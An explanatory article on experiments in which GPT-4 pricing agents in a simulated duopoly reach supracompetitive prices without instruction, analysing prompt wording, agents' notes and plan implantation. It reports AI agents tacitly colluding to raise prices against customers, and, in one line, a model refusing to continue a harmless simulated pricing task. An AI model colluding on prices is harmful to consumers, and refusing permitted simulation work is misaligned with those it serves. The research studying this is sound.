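# Long-run profit instructions and collusive pricing by language-model agents

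## What counts as collusive pricing, and why does patience matter to it?

Algorithmic pricing means using software to set prices. Hotels and airlines have done this for decades, and online sellers followed. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Some newer tools use a large language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT. A language-model pricing agent is a program that prompts such a model in each period to read the market record and choose a price for one firm. The agent's principal is the firm or whoever else it acts for. The principal writes the agent's instructions in ordinary language and may ask for little more than high long-run profit.

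Economists are interested in language-model agents because the agents tend to settle on high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two of them compete in a simulated market and saw prices well above the competitive level. Nobody had told either agent to collude, but the instructions did stress long-run profit. Patience matters a great deal in the economic theory of collusion, because a seller who cares about next year's profit has a reason not to undercut a rival today. So perhaps a firm could make its agent collude simply by telling it to be patient. To judge that idea, we first need to know what collusion is, how economists measure it and how much patience it requires.

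Explicit collusion is an agreement, like the one in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, where two widget merchants meet in a tavern and plan to raise their prices together. US law has long forbidden this. Tacit collusion involves no agreement or message. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, and it would lose more in the resulting price war than it gained from the cut. Antitrust policy has been fairly lenient towards tacit collusion, partly, as Calvano and colleagues note, because regulators thought human managers would find it extremely difficult to achieve.

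Software complicates this, since two programs can arrive at high prices when no manager intended it. Fish and colleagues call this autonomous algorithmic collusion. Their definition is deliberately broad and comes from earlier work by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn. It covers cases in which learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. "Supracompetitive" means above the competitive price, so applying the definition correctly depends on having an accurate competitive benchmark.

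### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use the same artificial market, which later researchers copied from Calvano and colleagues. Two firms sell one product each. In every period, both firms set their prices at the same time, customers respond, and each firm records its profit. The firms can see past prices when they set new ones. Economists call this repeated Bertrand competition.

A logit demand function decides how much each firm sells. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, it sells

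$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units. One can picture 100 customers, each of whom buys a single unit from one of the firms or goes home with nothing. The number $a_i$ is the quality of the product and equals 2 for both firms. The number $a_0$ is the appeal of going home with nothing (the "outside option") and equals 0. The parameter $\mu$, set at 0.25, measures how different the two products are in customers' eyes; as it approaches zero, the slightly cheaper firm takes nearly all the buyers. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the profit of firm $i$ in a period is $(p_i-1)\,q_i$.

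The factor of 100 has no economic meaning. Fish and colleagues added it because "80.4 units sold" is probably a more natural input for a language model than "0.804". They also multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the size of the numbers affects the model's behavior, and then divided the results by the same factor.

The competitive price, or Bertrand–Nash price, is the one at which neither firm can raise its profit in a single period by changing its own price. For this demand function that condition comes to

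$$p-1=\frac{\mu}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the firm's share of the 100 customers. At the solution each firm serves 47.1 of them, the margin is $0.25/(1-0.471)\approx 0.47$, and the price is about 1.47. The joint-monopoly price is the one a single owner of both firms would choose. The condition looks almost the same, except that the owner does not mind losing a customer from one product to the other and worries only about those who stop buying:

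$$p-1=\frac{\mu}{1-2s}.$$

Now each product sells 36.5 units, 27 customers buy nothing, and the price is about 1.92. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two benchmarks, 1.47 and 1.92.

The competitive price in this market is 1.47, which is 47 per cent above cost. The products are imperfect substitutes, so each firm has some loyal customers who will pay more for its product. A large margin is therefore not in itself a sign of collusion, and any claim of collusion has to compare prices with 1.47 rather than with cost.

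The table gives sales and profits for the two benchmarks and for two ways firm A might undercut a rival that charges the joint-monopoly price. These figures are calculated directly from the demand function, using more precise prices (1.473 and 1.925), and are not experimental results.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Units A | Units B | Profit A | Profit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
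| Both charge the joint-monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| A makes its most profitable cut | 1.66 | 1.92 | 62.2 | 21.7 | 41.17 | 20.08 |
| A cuts to the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.92 | 77.8 | 12.8 | 36.79 | 11.80 |

From the first two rows comes the usual measure of how far a pair of firms has moved towards monopoly, the profit gain index:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-22.29}{33.75-22.29},$$

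where $\pi$ is the average profit per firm. It is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the full monopoly profit.

The index does not rise in proportion to prices. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, each earns 30.42, which is 71 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. Near the monopoly price the profit curve is almost flat, so two firms that overshoot and charge 2.00 still earn 33.33 each, although customers pay 0.30 more per unit than at 1.70. A study that reports only profits can therefore hide a good deal of variation in price. Reporting only prices can make firms that overshoot look more successful at colluding than they are.

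### Patience and the temptation to undercut

The third row of the table shows why collusion is difficult. Two firms that both charge 1.92 earn 33.75 each, but either could cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41.17 in that period, while its rival's profit would fall below the competitive level. If the market lasted only one period, both firms would see this and the high price could not survive. In a repeated market, the rival can respond, and whether that deters a firm from cutting its price depends on how much the firm cares about later periods.

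Economists express that care as a discount factor, $\delta$, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. With $\delta=0.95$, profit ten periods away counts for about 60 per cent as much as profit now. A seller with $\delta=0$ values only this period's profit, and economists call it myopic.

The simplest deterrent in the theory is the grim trigger. Both firms charge the high price until one of them cuts, and from then on both charge the competitive price for ever. Write $\pi^C$ for the profit from colluding, $\pi^D$ for the profit in the period of the cut (the deviation) and $\pi^N$ for the competitive profit. A firm that goes along with the high price earns $\pi^C$ in every period, and the discounted sum of that stream is

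$$\pi^C+\delta\pi^C+\delta^2\pi^C+\dots=\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}.$$

A firm that cuts earns $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ ever after, which is worth

$$\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

Going along is at least as good as cutting when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives the threshold:

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

With the figures from the table, this threshold is $(41.17-33.75)/(41.17-22.29)$, or about 0.39. Cutting the price brings in an extra 7.42 once and costs 11.46 in every later period, so a firm need not be very patient to resist it. At $\delta=0.95$, going along earns a total discounted profit of 675, against 465 for cutting. At $\delta=0.2$, cutting earns more, 46.7 against 42.2. The 0.39 result is consistent with the grim-trigger threshold of about 40 per cent that Calvano and colleagues give for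 their baseline market.

Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula in a simplified model, where a firm may charge only the target price or the competitive price. A cheater in that model must cut its price from 1.92 to 1.47, further than the most profitable cut, so it earns 36.79 instead of 41.17. Because the cheater gains less, less patience is enough to deter it, and the threshold falls to about 0.21. Their proof uses a linear demand function while their experiments use the logit one, so 0.21 illustrates their formula and is not a number they report. They offer the model as a guide to the direction of effects, and the restriction matters little for that purpose, but 0.39 is the better estimate of the threshold for this market.

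Their model also shows that firms need more patience to hold a higher price, which matters more for interpreting the experiments than the first result. The same is true in the logit market when a firm can choose how far to undercut its rival. Two firms aiming for a price of 1.70 need a discount factor of only about 0.17, and this threshold falls towards zero as the target price falls towards 1.47. Theory therefore predicts that firms with a discount factor below 0.39 can't hold the full monopoly price, at least under grim trigger, but can still hold a lower price above the competitive level.

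These thresholds are also low by the standards of ordinary business, so only extreme impatience would break up collusion in this market. The discount factor $\delta$ applies from one period to the next, so a firm that resets its prices daily and discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a daily $\delta$ of about 0.9997. Even a firm that valued tomorrow's profit at half of today's would be patient enough to keep its price at 1.92.

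According to the folk theorem, which economists proved in several versions for repeated games, a high price can be an equilibrium when sellers are patient enough. In an equilibrium, neither seller gains by departing from its strategy as long as the other keeps to its own. Patience makes collusion possible but not certain, because there are other equilibria. Charging 1.47 in every period, whatever has happened before, is an equilibrium for sellers of any patience, and there are also equilibria at a range of prices between 1.47 and the high price. The theory does not predict which of these outcomes a given pair of sellers will reach.

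The theory therefore gives only limited support to the idea that asking an agent to be patient will make it collude. An instruction that lowered the agent's discount factor from $\delta=0.95$ to $\delta=0$ would remove every collusive equilibrium, so prices should fall. An instruction that lowered it only to 0.6 would leave the monopoly price as sustainable as before. If prices changed anyway, the cause would have to be how the agent chooses among the possible outcomes, or some other effect of the words. This reasoning assumes that a sentence or a discount factor in a prompt changes how the agent weighs later profit, which only experiments can establish.

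### High prices without threats

Grim trigger is one example of a reward-punishment strategy, a pricing rule that responds to a rival's low price with low prices for a time and to a high price with high prices. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in treating such a strategy as the essence of collusion. By that standard, a high price alone does not prove collusion, because each seller may have failed to notice that it could earn more by cutting its price.

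Algorithms can keep prices high without colluding. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak let simple learning algorithms choose how much to produce, and the algorithms held output down, which kept prices up. Some of these algorithms were myopic and had no memory of past actions, so they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by the threat of punishment. Yet they restricted output even more than the far-sighted ones, which looks like poor learning rather than collusion. The distinction affects the remedy, because a firm will presumably get rid of software that misses easy profits but has no reason to get rid of software that colludes successfully.

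A more recent paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues, makes the boundary harder to draw. It studies a market where one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, roughly one that in hindsight does about as well as the best single price it could have stuck to. The other seller draws its price at random in each period from a fixed set of probabilities and ignores its rival, so it cannot make threats. The best such strategy gives very high prices a high probability. Quanta Magazine explains that this leads the learning algorithm to raise its prices, and the other seller profits by undercutting it now and then. The paper proves that some pairs of strategies of this kind lead to near-monopoly prices and are in equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. It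 suggests that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to cover such cases.

Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that collusion requires two parties, and that each must have some way to decline. In his work, two sellers that both use a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm always have competitive prices at equilibrium, so he would ban all other algorithms.

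The broad definition of Fish and colleagues is convenient for experiments because prices are easy to observe and strategies are not. It also fits the harm to customers, since a price of 1.80 costs them the same whether or not a threat supports it. But the patience threshold of 0.39 applies only when fear of retaliation keeps prices high. In that case, making the agents short-sighted should lower prices. If agents price high because they have not found the profitable cut, or out of some habit from their training, there is no particular reason to expect short-sightedness to lower prices. A high price in an experiment is compatible with either explanation, so evidence about the agents' strategies has to come from something other than the price level.

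### The Q-learning precedent

Before language models, the main evidence that software could learn to collude unprompted came from Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues tested a version that chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last period. It keeps a table of 3,375 entries, each estimating the discounted profit from charging a particular price now, given the two prices charged last period. After every period it updates the entry it has just used. It mostly picks the price with the best estimate and sometimes a random one, with the random choices fading out over time. Pairs of these algorithms ended with a profit gain of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the learning settings. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in return, and both prices then rose again, usually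 returning to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lost money for the algorithm that made it. The algorithms had learned a reward-punishment scheme that nobody had programmed. It was more forgiving than grim trigger, which never appeared.

The same study also tested the effect of patience directly. In Q-learning the discount factor, $\delta$, is a number in the updating rule, so the researchers could lower it without changing the rest of the program. The profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at $\delta=0.35$, which is close to nothing because the coarse price grid can produce about 12 per cent by itself. The fall began well before $\delta$ reached 0.40, the theoretical threshold. Over that range the monopoly price was still sustainable but the algorithms reached it less fully, so patience affected which outcome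 these programs found as well as which outcomes were possible. At still lower values of $\delta$ the profit gain rose slightly, which the researchers attributed to the fact that changing $\delta$ also changes how quickly the algorithm replaces old information with new. An experimenter who works through the prompt cannot set a language model's discount factor in this way.

One objection to the realism of the Q-learning results is that the algorithms learn too slowly. At a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, and Calvano and colleagues concede that this means several years or more even if each period lasts only a few minutes. Profits begin to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation beforehand, but the training transfers badly. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to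 about 20 per cent, and the algorithms had to learn to coordinate again, though this took less than a tenth of the original time. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel find that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

The other objection is that a rival can exploit a trained algorithm. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, built an attacker that tries out prices, maps how its opponent reacts to each and follows the most profitable cycle. In a version of the market with zero costs and prices between 0 and 1, the attacker earned 0.363 per period against an algorithm of the Calvano type, which earned 0.229. Two other Q-learning designs ended up with no profit. Calvano and colleagues had judged that even a clever opponent could gain very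 little by exploiting their trained algorithms. The differences in costs and price grid may explain part of the disagreement. The exploited firm can also respond by retraining its algorithm. Still, a manager who read both papers would hesitate to leave such a program running unsupervised.

The first objection does not apply to language models. Their developers have already trained them on huge collections of text, so a firm can start using one to set prices the same day, and the runs in which Fish and colleagues found high prices lasted only 300 periods. The response to the objection about exploitation is weaker. Fish and colleagues point out that language models perform well in a wide range of environments, which makes it plausible that one would detect a rival taking advantage of it and adapt. But general ability is weaker evidence than a trial against an opponent built to exploit the model.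 Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel also object that in the Q-learning experiments both firms run the same algorithm with the same settings from the same starting moment. In their view, that degree of synchronisation would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. Pre-training does not answer this objection, but two firms that rent the same language model from the same supplier might come close to that synchronisation without ever having communicated.

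## How does a language model set prices in these experiments, and what did rewording its instructions change?

Fish and colleagues tested a language model in this market by replacing the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues with agents that run on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They collected the main data in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results are old for this field, though later studies still copy the design. The first version of the paper dates from March 2024, and the current version, from August 2026, includes several added checks.

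Each run pairs two agents for 300 periods. In every period, a program writes a prompt for each agent, sends it to GPT-4 as a single message and extracts a price from the reply. GPT-4 retains nothing between queries, so each prompt must contain any market information the agent is meant to use.

### One period, step by step

The prompt opens with the prompt prefix, a short paragraph that states the agent's goal and is the part the researchers vary between treatments. The prompt then gives the cost of each unit and a price ceiling, which it describes as the most any customer would pay. With a cost of $1, the ceiling is $4.51, about 2.34 times the joint-monopoly price of $1.92. The description is not strictly true, because the demand function leaves a little demand at any price, but at $4.51 even a seller without a rival would sell less than a hundredth of a unit. The researchers included the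 ceiling to deter absurdly high prices, and it is too far above the monopoly price to reveal it.

The agent then sees two text files, one for plans and one for insights, containing what it wrote in them in the previous period. The market record follows and covers up to 100 past periods. It lists the agent's own price, sales and profit, and the rival's price, all rounded to two decimals.

The prompt ends with a form in which the agent writes its observations, then the new contents of the two files, and finally a price as a bare number. The new contents overwrite the old, so the agent loses any insight it does not copy over. Once both agents have answered, the program calculates each firm's sales and profit from the demand function, adds them to the record and starts the next period. The researchers left GPT-4 at its default level of randomness, so two agents in identical positions may choose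 different prices, and no two runs are the same.

In their early experiments in 2023, Fish and colleagues had the agent type commands instead of filling in a form. They showed some of the failures in a talk in April 2025. One agent entered the letter C as its price, and another invented an error message. With the form, GPT-4 gave an unusable answer to only 0.3 per cent of queries in the single-seller runs, and the program repeated those queries.

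The agent is not given the demand function and has to infer from the record how sales respond to prices. It is also not told the rival's sales or profit, that the rival is a computer program, or that it uses the same model. The two agents cannot exchange messages, so they can signal to each other only through prices. The experiment's queries are not used to train GPT-4, so one agent's text cannot influence the other through training. The instructions do not suggest matching a high price or retaliating against a low one.

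The prompt doesn't give a discount factor either, so the agent has to decide for itself what "the long run" means. The prompt also omits the fact that the run stops after 300 periods, and this omission keeps collusion possible in theory. If two fully rational sellers knew which period was the last, theory would predict the competitive price throughout. Neither would have a reason to price above the competitive level in the last period, so doing so in the period before would earn no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

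The form in which the agent receives its information may matter as much as the information itself. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in a market with identical products, where the lower price wins every buyer. In the first, as in the experiment of Fish and colleagues, the model names one price per period and sees the rival's past prices in full. Pairs of these agents could keep prices high. In the second, which costs less to run, the software queries the model only once every 25 periods. The model reads a summary of past results and returns a set of probabilities, from which the software draws the prices for the next 25 periods. Pairs of these agents moved towards the competitive price. The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the feature responsible. But a firm that queried the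 model less often to save money might well end up with lower prices than Fish and colleagues found.

### The view from period 10

Fish and colleagues print a complete prompt from period 10 of a run with a cost of $1. Its opening lines differ from both prefixes in the main experiment, so it illustrates the format but not the results. The table shows the record the agent received, here with the oldest period first.

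| Period | Own price | Rival's price | Own units sold | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.19 | 21.19 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.78 | 48.60 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

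The two sellers' prices start far apart but are equal by period 8. The rival probably based its opening price of 3.75 on the ceiling, since the only other number it had was the cost. The profit of 32.66 in period 9 is about 90 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Prices are also falling, as the agent sets its price 5 or 10 cents below the rival's last one from period 6 on, and the rival is doing much the same by the end. Nine periods are too few to tell where prices would stop falling.

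The agent's notes from period 9 don't match its prices. It had written in its insights file that the ideal price "seems to be around 0.25-0.5 below the competitor's price", and it planned to stay in that range. But it had not priced 0.25 to 0.5 below its rival in any earlier period. Its best results, in periods 4 and 5, came when it priced 0.75 and 0.60 below a rival that was charging far too much. In the same reply as the plan, the agent chose a price of 1.80, only 5 cents below the rival's last price.

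We can check the advice using the demand function. If the rival charges 1.80, the most profitable price for the next period is about 1.61, which would earn 36.4. Matching the rival would earn 32.66, undercutting it by 0.25 would earn 35.9, and undercutting it by 0.50 would earn only 25.1. The agent's rule would therefore have earned more than matching at the low end of its range and less at the high end, but the agent did not follow the rule. A plan in the notes is thus weak evidence about why the agent chose a price, unless an experiment shows that changing the plan changes the price.

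### A test of competence, and of the notes

Before pairing any agents, Fish and colleagues had each of five language models run a market alone. They treated finding the best price as a minimum requirement, because an agent that cannot do so alone might charge too much in a duopoly out of incompetence. Under the demand function, the best price for a single seller with one product is about 1.80, below the joint-monopoly price of 1.92.

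The researchers gave each model three runs of 300 periods. They counted a run as successful if prices in the last 100 periods, excluding the highest and lowest tenth, stayed within 5 per cent of the best price. Only GPT-4 succeeded, and it did so in all three runs. It came close to the best price within 100 periods, and in 96 per cent of the periods after that it earned at least 99 per cent of the maximum possible profit. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price every time, and GPT-3.5 settled in only one run, also on a wrong price. Llama 2 Chat 13B never filled in the form correctly. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once on the grounds that pricing advice could "potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

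GPT-4's success makes incompetence a less likely explanation for the high prices that followed. Incompetence is still possible, because a market is harder to learn when a rival keeps changing its price.

Fish and colleagues also used the single-seller market to test whether the agent needed its notes. They ran 12 markets with the standard agent and 12 in which they erased both its files, the plans and the insights, after every period. The standard agent reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs, and the agent without notes reached it in 6. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that wide would arise by chance a little over 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers erased only the insights, the agent reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs, and when they erased only the plans, it did so in 11. Apparently either file can largely substitute for the other.

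In all four versions the agent wrote both files before choosing a price, so it had the same opportunity to reason in each. The agent without notes had the same 100 periods of prices and profits as the others, but not its earlier conclusions about them. It therefore had to interpret up to 100 lines of figures from scratch every period, and it could not know that it was halfway through a test of, say, slightly higher prices. This is probably why it failed so often, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

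Notes can also preserve a mistake, because an agent that keeps copying out the same price range has little reason to look below it. The paper lists many sentences from the agents' plans in the later two-seller runs, including one from period 166 in which an agent intends to keep its price in "the profitable range of $2.3-$2.33". Its cost must have been $1, since the other two currency scales have costs of $3.20 and $10. If its rival charged the same price, each firm was earning between 23.2 and 24.4, barely more than the 22.29 it would earn under competition. Each could have earned almost 10 more if both had lowered their prices to $1.92.

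### Two ways to ask for profit

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues compared two prompt prefixes, P1 and P2. Both begin with the same three sentences, which describe the task, mention the data and files, and make it the agent's top priority to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". Both then instruct the agent to explore many different pricing strategies.

The rest of the wording differs between P1 and P2. In P1, the researchers reminded the agent that its primary goal was to maximise profit and told it that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In P2, they encouraged it to include "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and told it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They also advised it to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn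 more.

A shop owner could write either prefix, and neither contains a plan to fix prices.

P1 and P2 also put equal emphasis on the long run, at least in their wording, since each uses the phrase "in the long run" once, in the opening they share. Fish and colleagues describe P1 as repeating the importance of long-run profit, but the sentence it adds mentions only profit, not when the firm should earn it. Comparing P1 with P2 therefore cannot show how an instruction to care about the long run affects prices. That would take a prefix that changes how the agent should weigh early and late profit, which the researchers later tried with P3.

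### What happened to prices

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets for each prefix, seven at each of the three currency scales. Both agents in a market had the same prefix. The researchers averaged prices and profits over the last 50 of the 300 periods, after the agents had had plenty of time to learn.

Both prefixes led to prices above the competitive level. P2 had the milder effect, with an average price of 1.689 and an average profit of 28.6 per firm. That price is almost halfway from the competitive to the joint-monopoly level, and the profit gain index is 0.55. Customers paid about 15 per cent more than under competition, even though the agents' instructions included an explicit reminder that a lower price sells more.

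P1 led to substantially higher prices, in some runs above the joint-monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. The price difference between the prefixes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p below 0.00001). The researchers used only one firm's price from each run in this test, because two firms in the same market react to each other and counting both would have overstated the evidence.

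The difference in profit is less certain (p below 0.05), probably because when a P1 pair overshoots the monopoly price, the price gap between the prefixes widens but the profit gap narrows. Overshooting also suggests that the agents charged high prices without having calculated exactly which price would be most profitable for a cartel.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a market where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, 300 periods take less than two weeks, while the million or so that the Q-learning programs needed would take 114 years.

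The result does not depend entirely on GPT-4. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave the same prefixes to DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and again found higher prices under P1 than under P2. Prices were lower overall than with GPT-4, however, and the P2 average fell below the competitive price.

### Which words mattered?

The experiment shows that rewording the prefix changed prices, but not which words were responsible. Unlike P1, P2 invites risk-taking, mentions undercutting, advises against settling too early and has no warning about profitability. Any of these differences might have produced the gap, alone or together. It is also unclear whether P1 raised prices or P2 lowered them, because the researchers used the shared opening by itself only in the single-seller market and so had no two-seller baseline.

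Fish and colleagues tested one possible explanation for the higher prices under P1, which was that the P1 agents did not know a lower price would win customers. P2 includes the information that higher prices reduce sales, and P1 does not. Earlier work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that Q-learning programs behave very differently once they have this information. In September 2025, Fish and colleagues asked new agents with no market record whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more. The agents answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials under each prefix.

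So the P1 agents already had this information. But an agent that answers a direct question correctly may still make little use of the answer when it sets a price, and the sentence in P2 reminds the agent of undercutting in each of the 300 periods. The agents' plans fit this explanation, since undercutting appears far more often under P2 and worries about price wars appear more often under P1.

Part of the gap may also come from P1 agents searching less, rather than from greater skill at sustaining a high price. P2 invites the agent to explore, so it tries more prices, including aggressive ones, and has more chances to discover that a price cut raises its profit in that period. A P1 agent that heeds its warning may avoid the experiments that would have taught it this.

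### Random demand and unequal products

In the basic market, the same pair of prices always produces the same sales, which makes learning easier than in a real shop. Fish and colleagues also tested a less predictable market, where they drew the appeal of buying nothing, $a_0$, at random each period from −0.05, 0 and 0.05. They added a sentence to both prefixes to warn the agent that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In 21 runs per prefix, prices were again supracompetitive under both, and P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p < 0.001).

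The disturbance was small. Under the demand function, a firm would sell between 34.4 and 38.4 units at the joint-monopoly price, depending on the draw, and between 46.5 and 47.6 at the competitive price. The agents could also still see each other's prices. In many real markets, a firm that loses customers cannot be sure whether demand is weak or a rival has secretly cut its price, which makes collusion harder to sustain. The check shows that the agents cope with slightly noisy profits, but it does not test whether they could keep prices high if price cuts were hard to detect.

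In a harder test, Fish and colleagues raised the quality of one firm's product from 2 to 2.75 and left the other at 2. The competitive prices then differ, at about 1.86 for the better product and 1.34 for the weaker one, so the firm with the better product would charge more even without collusion.

The monopoly outcome is also a much less attractive target. A single owner of both products would charge about 2.38 for each and sell almost entirely the better one. The weaker firm would earn about 5.4 per period, compared with 9.4 under competition, so without a way to share profits it would have no reason to charge that price. Yet both firms in the experiment charged supracompetitive prices and earned more than their competitive profits. They must have found prices well short of the joint maximum that benefited them both, without communicating or having a common benchmark. P1 agents again charged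 more than P2 agents at each quality level, but with only 12 runs per prefix the difference is marginally significant (p below 0.10).

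## Why did the agents keep prices high?

Fish and colleagues argue that the agents kept prices high partly because they expected a price cut to start a price war. If so, their prices should depend on how patient they are. But there are other possible explanations. GPT-4 may have imitated the cautious tone of business writing without working out how the rival would react. The agents may have settled on a price too early and never learned what a lower one would earn. Or the P1 agents may have known less about demand than the P2 agents.

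The demand explanation is the weakest, since the P1 agents answered correctly when asked whether undercutting a rival sells more. But nobody asked them how much more it sells, which determines whether a price cut is profitable. When both firms charge the joint-monopoly price, a firm that cuts to 1.66 sells 62 units instead of 36 and earns more. If it sold only 45, it would earn less. An agent can learn these numbers only by trying low prices, so two agents that start with the same knowledge may know different things by period 250.

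### What the agents wrote about price wars

Each agent writes a plan in every period, so the 42 runs of the main experiment produced 25,200 plans. Fish and colleagues split them into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". P1 agents wrote about 60 per cent of these, although they wrote slightly less than half of all the sentences.

An agent might mention a price war because it wants to start one, so the researchers also sorted the 239 sentences by meaning. They used an embedding model, a program that turns sentences into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. They averaged the lists for four sentences such as "We should avoid a price war", did the same for four such as "We should start a price war", and checked which average each of the agents' sentences was closer to. They found that 221 sentences were closer to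 the "avoid" average and 18 to the "start" average. P1 agents wrote about 60 per cent of the 221.

The researchers checked this method on 14 test sentences, and it sorted all of them correctly. But eight of the 14 were the sentences used to define the two averages, so the check was not very demanding. The method also has no middle category for plans meant neither to avoid a price war nor to start one, such as one P2 agent's plan to hold its price at around $10 if a war broke out.

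A bigger problem is that these sentences are rare. Only one sentence in 400 expresses a wish to avoid a price war, and fewer than one plan in 100 can contain one. Agents often copy sentences from one plan into the next, so they may have expressed the wish on even fewer separate occasions. But a search for two phrases misses the same idea in other words, such as a P2 agent's plan to avoid "intense price competition". The count is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agents' plans took retaliation into account.

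Price-war language is more common with DeepSeek-V3.1, for which Garra found 1,610 sentences that mention a price war in the same number of runs. P1 agents wrote 73.5 per cent of the sentences about avoiding a war, and P2 agents wrote 69.7 per cent of those about starting one. The association between P1 and language about avoiding price wars is therefore not limited to GPT-4, but it does not establish causation.

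### Replacing an agent's plan

What an agent writes in its plan may not affect the price it sets. Fish and colleagues also had reason not to ask the agents how they would react to a price cut, since Manning, Zhu and Horton had found that language models are unreliable at describing their own strategies. Fish and colleagues therefore changed the plans and measured what happened to prices, a method they call implantation.

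Implantation works because a researcher can rewind a simulation. The researchers took a finished run and returned to the start of an early period. They left the market record unchanged, replaced the agent's whole plan with a single sentence and emptied its insights file. They then gave GPT-4 the altered prompt and compared the price it chose with the agent's original price for that period.

The researchers first implanted three sentences about price wars, all taken from P1 plans. One advises the agent to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They tried each sentence on both agents in all 42 markets, in each of periods 2 to 13, which gives 3,024 comparisons. They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting the rival, two from P1 plans and two from P2 plans, for another 4,032 comparisons. The table shows the average change in price, adjusted for the currency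 scale. The last row is the difference between the other two.

| Implanted plan | P1 runs | P2 runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

Both kinds of sentence moved prices in the direction their meaning implies. Fish and colleagues put each average effect at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, the gap between the joint-monopoly price and cost. That markup is 0.925, so each effect is closer to 4 per cent of it.

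The researchers acknowledge that the empty insights file complicates the result, since part of the price change may come from losing the insights rather than from the new sentences in the plan. But they emptied the file in both treatments, and prices moved in opposite directions. If losing the insights has the same effect in both, the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the sentences. It is less clear how much each set of sentences contributed. If an empty file lowers the price by 0.02 on its own, for example, then the price-war sentences raised it by about 0.06 and the undercutting sentences lowered it by only about 0.02. A third treatment with an empty insights file and a neutral plan would isolate the effect of the empty file.

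The difference between the prices charged with the two plans is about as large under P1 as under P2, but the original prices fall at different points between them. A P1 agent's original price was only 0.020 below what it charged with a plan to avoid price wars, and 0.050 above what it charged with a plan to undercut. For a P2 agent, the gaps were 0.058 and 0.025. So a P1 agent normally prices much as if it planned to avoid price wars, and a P2 agent prices more as if it planned to undercut. Fish and colleagues call this a "predisposition", and it is their best evidence that the prefix affects more than the few plans that mention price wars.

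It is harder to say what the agents are predisposed to, because all three price-war sentences combine a reason with advice about the price, such as not to lower it drastically. An agent that follows the advice will charge more whether or not the reason affects it. Isolating the reason's effect would require implanting the same advice with a different reason, for instance that customers dislike unstable prices. If the price rose as much, fear of a price war would not be needed to explain the result.

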